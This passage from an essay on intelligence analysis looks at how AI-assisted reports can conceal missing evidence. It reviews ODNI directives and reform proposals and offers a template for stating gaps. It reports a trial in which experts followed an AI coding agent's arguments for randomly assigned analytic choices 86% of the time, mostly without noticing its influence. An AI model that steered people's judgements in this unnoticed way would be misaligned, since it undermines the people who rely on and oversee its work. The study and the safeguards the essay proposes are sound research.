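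Readers can learn from a watermark that AI helped write a paragraph, but not that the AI searched only English-language reports. Traceability is more useful because readers can check what was in the file, but they can't trace an output to a document the system never received. ODNI also wants minimum standards for documenting training data, which might eventually help expose gaps in that data. The directive has no separate rule on reporting missing evidence, and leaves analytic bias to Directive 203. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public AI tools that staff use lawfully, without modification and on the same terms as everyone else.

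A section of a bill for fiscal year 2024 would have given the director 120 days to brief Congress on whether the older directives were adequate for AI, but AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Sec. 909*. Federal News Network reported that ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information, including AI-powered services. It too concerns what analysts used. All three directives appear on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list with a note that officials are reviewing intelligence policies.

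### Proposals for new rules

Pfaff, who teaches at National Intelligence University, made five recommendations in June 2026. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief on reforming analytic tradecraft proposes further changes and argues that Directive 505 only partly closes the gap between AI tools and the older standards. The table compares what each set of proposals could do about missing evidence.

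| Source | Proposal | Effect on missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pfaff | Separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts | Mainly labelling, though a prompt may show that the search was one-sided |
| Pfaff | Require dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis | A critic may think of evidence that the file lacks |
| Pfaff | Use several AI models together with human judgement | Little, if all of them read the same file |
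| Pfaff | Train analysts to recognise AI's limitations | Indirect; the examples are invented facts, bias and overconfidence |
| Pfaff | Keep audit logs and review mistakes | Can expose a gap, but often after the harm |
| The Cipher Brief | Record the data that the AI received | Shows what is in the file, so a reader can look for omissions |
| The Cipher Brief | Record prompts and the reasons for choosing a model | Mainly labelling |
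| The Cipher Brief | Show uncertainty in dashboards and graphics | Makes a known gap easier to see |

The proposal about graphics addresses a problem that the older rules mostly don't cover. The Cipher Brief compares ODNI's detailed endnote instructions to a publisher's style manual but finds little guidance on visual media, where a polished image can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. For example, a map might use white both for areas where patrols found nothing and for areas where nobody patrolled. Shading the unpatrolled areas grey would show the gap without added text.

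None of these proposals would require anyone to state what a search did not cover. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, the earlier proposal to keep a full record of each analysis, comes closer. It argues from the premise that finished reports usually leave out the source biases an analyst weighed. A full record would preserve them, but a minister with ten minutes is unlikely to search it, so the most important gap would still have to appear in the report itself.

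### Readers who follow the AI's lead

Readers might dismiss a warning, but there is also evidence that experts accept an AI's choices too easily. In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?* described a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect. Participants used an AI coding agent to analyse data on a farm advice programme and recommend whether to expand or end it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) identifies the agent as Claude Code, the company's own product.

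Participants made four analytical choices, each between two reasonable options: how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms to cover and how much weight to give each one. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Participants didn't know this, and the agent made the best honest case for its option. They followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed.

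The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, its preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This suggests that the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through those earlier choices.

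The choice of which farms to count shows how this could work. Farms joined the programme voluntarily, and the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Suppose the farms that joined gained 5% because they had the most to learn, while the average farm would gain 2% (both figures are invented). An analyst who counts only the farms that joined will recommend expansion, and one who considers the whole membership will recommend ending the programme. Both calculations are correct, so a reader can't find the problem by checking the arithmetic.

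When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned its influence, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This is a problem for Pfaff's first proposal because people may not know which contributions to label. An automatic log would be more reliable. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) suggests giving the agent standing instructions to make such choices explicit and explain why the analyst might choose differently.

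Working without the agent would have its own drawbacks. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, 55% of analyses by people without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of analyses by people with it. People without AI also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes compared with 65. But the researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

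The trial measured whether people deferred to an agent's preferences, not how they respond to a reported gap. It also can't show whether deferring made their answers less accurate, because both options were reasonable. If readers treat a reported gap the way participants treated the agent's preferences, most will accept it. They might then just as readily accept a false assurance that nothing important is missing.

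People may also believe that evidence is missing and still not fully correct for it. In Enke's experiment, a hint about the hidden numbers removed less than half of the error, even though participants knew the exact rule that hid them. Readers of an intelligence report seldom know such a rule.

### When every report carries a warning

A warning is useful if it makes readers rely less on the assessments that are wrong. If it makes them rely less on all assessments, they may do worse than with no warning. Suppose an AI analyst gets 70 of 100 assessments right, and readers who set an assessment aside use their own judgement, which is right half the time. Readers who accept all 100 assessments will be right 70 times, while readers who set them all aside will be right 50 times on average.

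| Warning | Assessments that readers follow | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 |
| The same caution on all 100, so that readers set aside 40 at random | 60 | 62 |
| A specific warning on 25, of which 20 are wrong | 75 | 77.5 |

The standard caution reduces reliance more than the specific warning does, but it also reduces accuracy. An experiment that measured only reliance would therefore make the worse warning look better. A good test would include both complete and incomplete files and measure whether readers made better decisions on each.

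Readers may also stop noticing a caution that appears on every report. The bypassed alerts before the Minab strike may be an example, although officials reportedly ignored them to save time. The Cipher Brief warns that analysts' tradecraft could similarly become a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". A compulsory "gaps" box would encourage this, because the quickest way to fill it is to copy the text from the previous report.

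### A usable statement of gaps

A specific statement can still be short. This invented one concerns the patrols.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judgement | Roughly even chance (53%) that the site is active |
| Searched | All patrol reports that the officer forwarded; six found, all positive |
| Not searched | Reports that the officer did not forward; the vehicle log |
| Missing item that would most change the conclusion | The number of patrols. With 13 or fewer, the site is probably active; with 14 or more, probably inactive |
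| Who could obtain it | The vehicle clerk, within an hour |

Directive 203 already asks analysts for some of this, including knowledge gaps and, where appropriate, signs that would change a judgement. The account of the search and the name of someone to ask go beyond the directive. Stating the threshold of 13 or 14 patrols also lets a commander use the clerk's answer without waiting for a new assessment.

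The analyst should first report the missing item most likely to change the decision, even if it isn't the largest. Suppose there are also 500 pages of untranslated radio transcripts. Reading them would take a week and raise the chance of a correct call from 53% to 60%. The clerk could supply the number of patrols within an hour, which would raise the chance to 82%, so the commander should call the clerk first. A list that began with the transcripts would be accurate, but it would lead the commander to start with the less useful item.

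Software can fill in the "searched" line from a log. The next line is harder to fill in because it can list only sources that somebody knows about. Choosing the most important missing item also takes judgement, and a model that has misunderstood the question may choose badly, even if it was trained to report gaps.

### Who has to fill the gap

A statement of gaps can protect the analyst more than it helps the reader. If the commander raids the site and finds it empty, the analyst can point to the warning, even though it gave the commander no evidence beyond the same six reports. This is a serious objection on Martin's account of intelligence as delegation, because an analyst who lists unanswered questions hands part of the job back to the people least able to do it.

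But a statement can improve a decision even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose a raid gains 4 points if the site is active and loses 10 if it is inactive, while staying away scores 0. A commander who believes the site is 98% likely to be active expects to gain about 3.7 points from a raid. At 53%, the commander expects to lose about 2.6 points, and so should wait for the clerk's answer.

That benefit depends on the commander being able to wait and somebody asking the clerk. The 1972 warning that American agencies could miss an Indian nuclear test didn't give anyone enough reason to fill the gap.

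The analyst's office should therefore request the missing item when it sends the report, rather than leave this to the reader. An AI analyst could draft the message to the clerk, but a named person should remain responsible for the request until an answer arrives. This fits the existing directives, under which analytic offices work with collectors and staff stay accountable for analysis that uses AI.

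An agency could test the objection that reporting gaps merely shifts responsibility by recording whether anyone pursued each gap and whether the answer changed the judgement. If collectors pursued only five of 100 gaps reported in a year, the objection would be mostly right. If they pursued 60 and the answers reversed 15 judgements, the reports would be improving the evidence as well as describing it.
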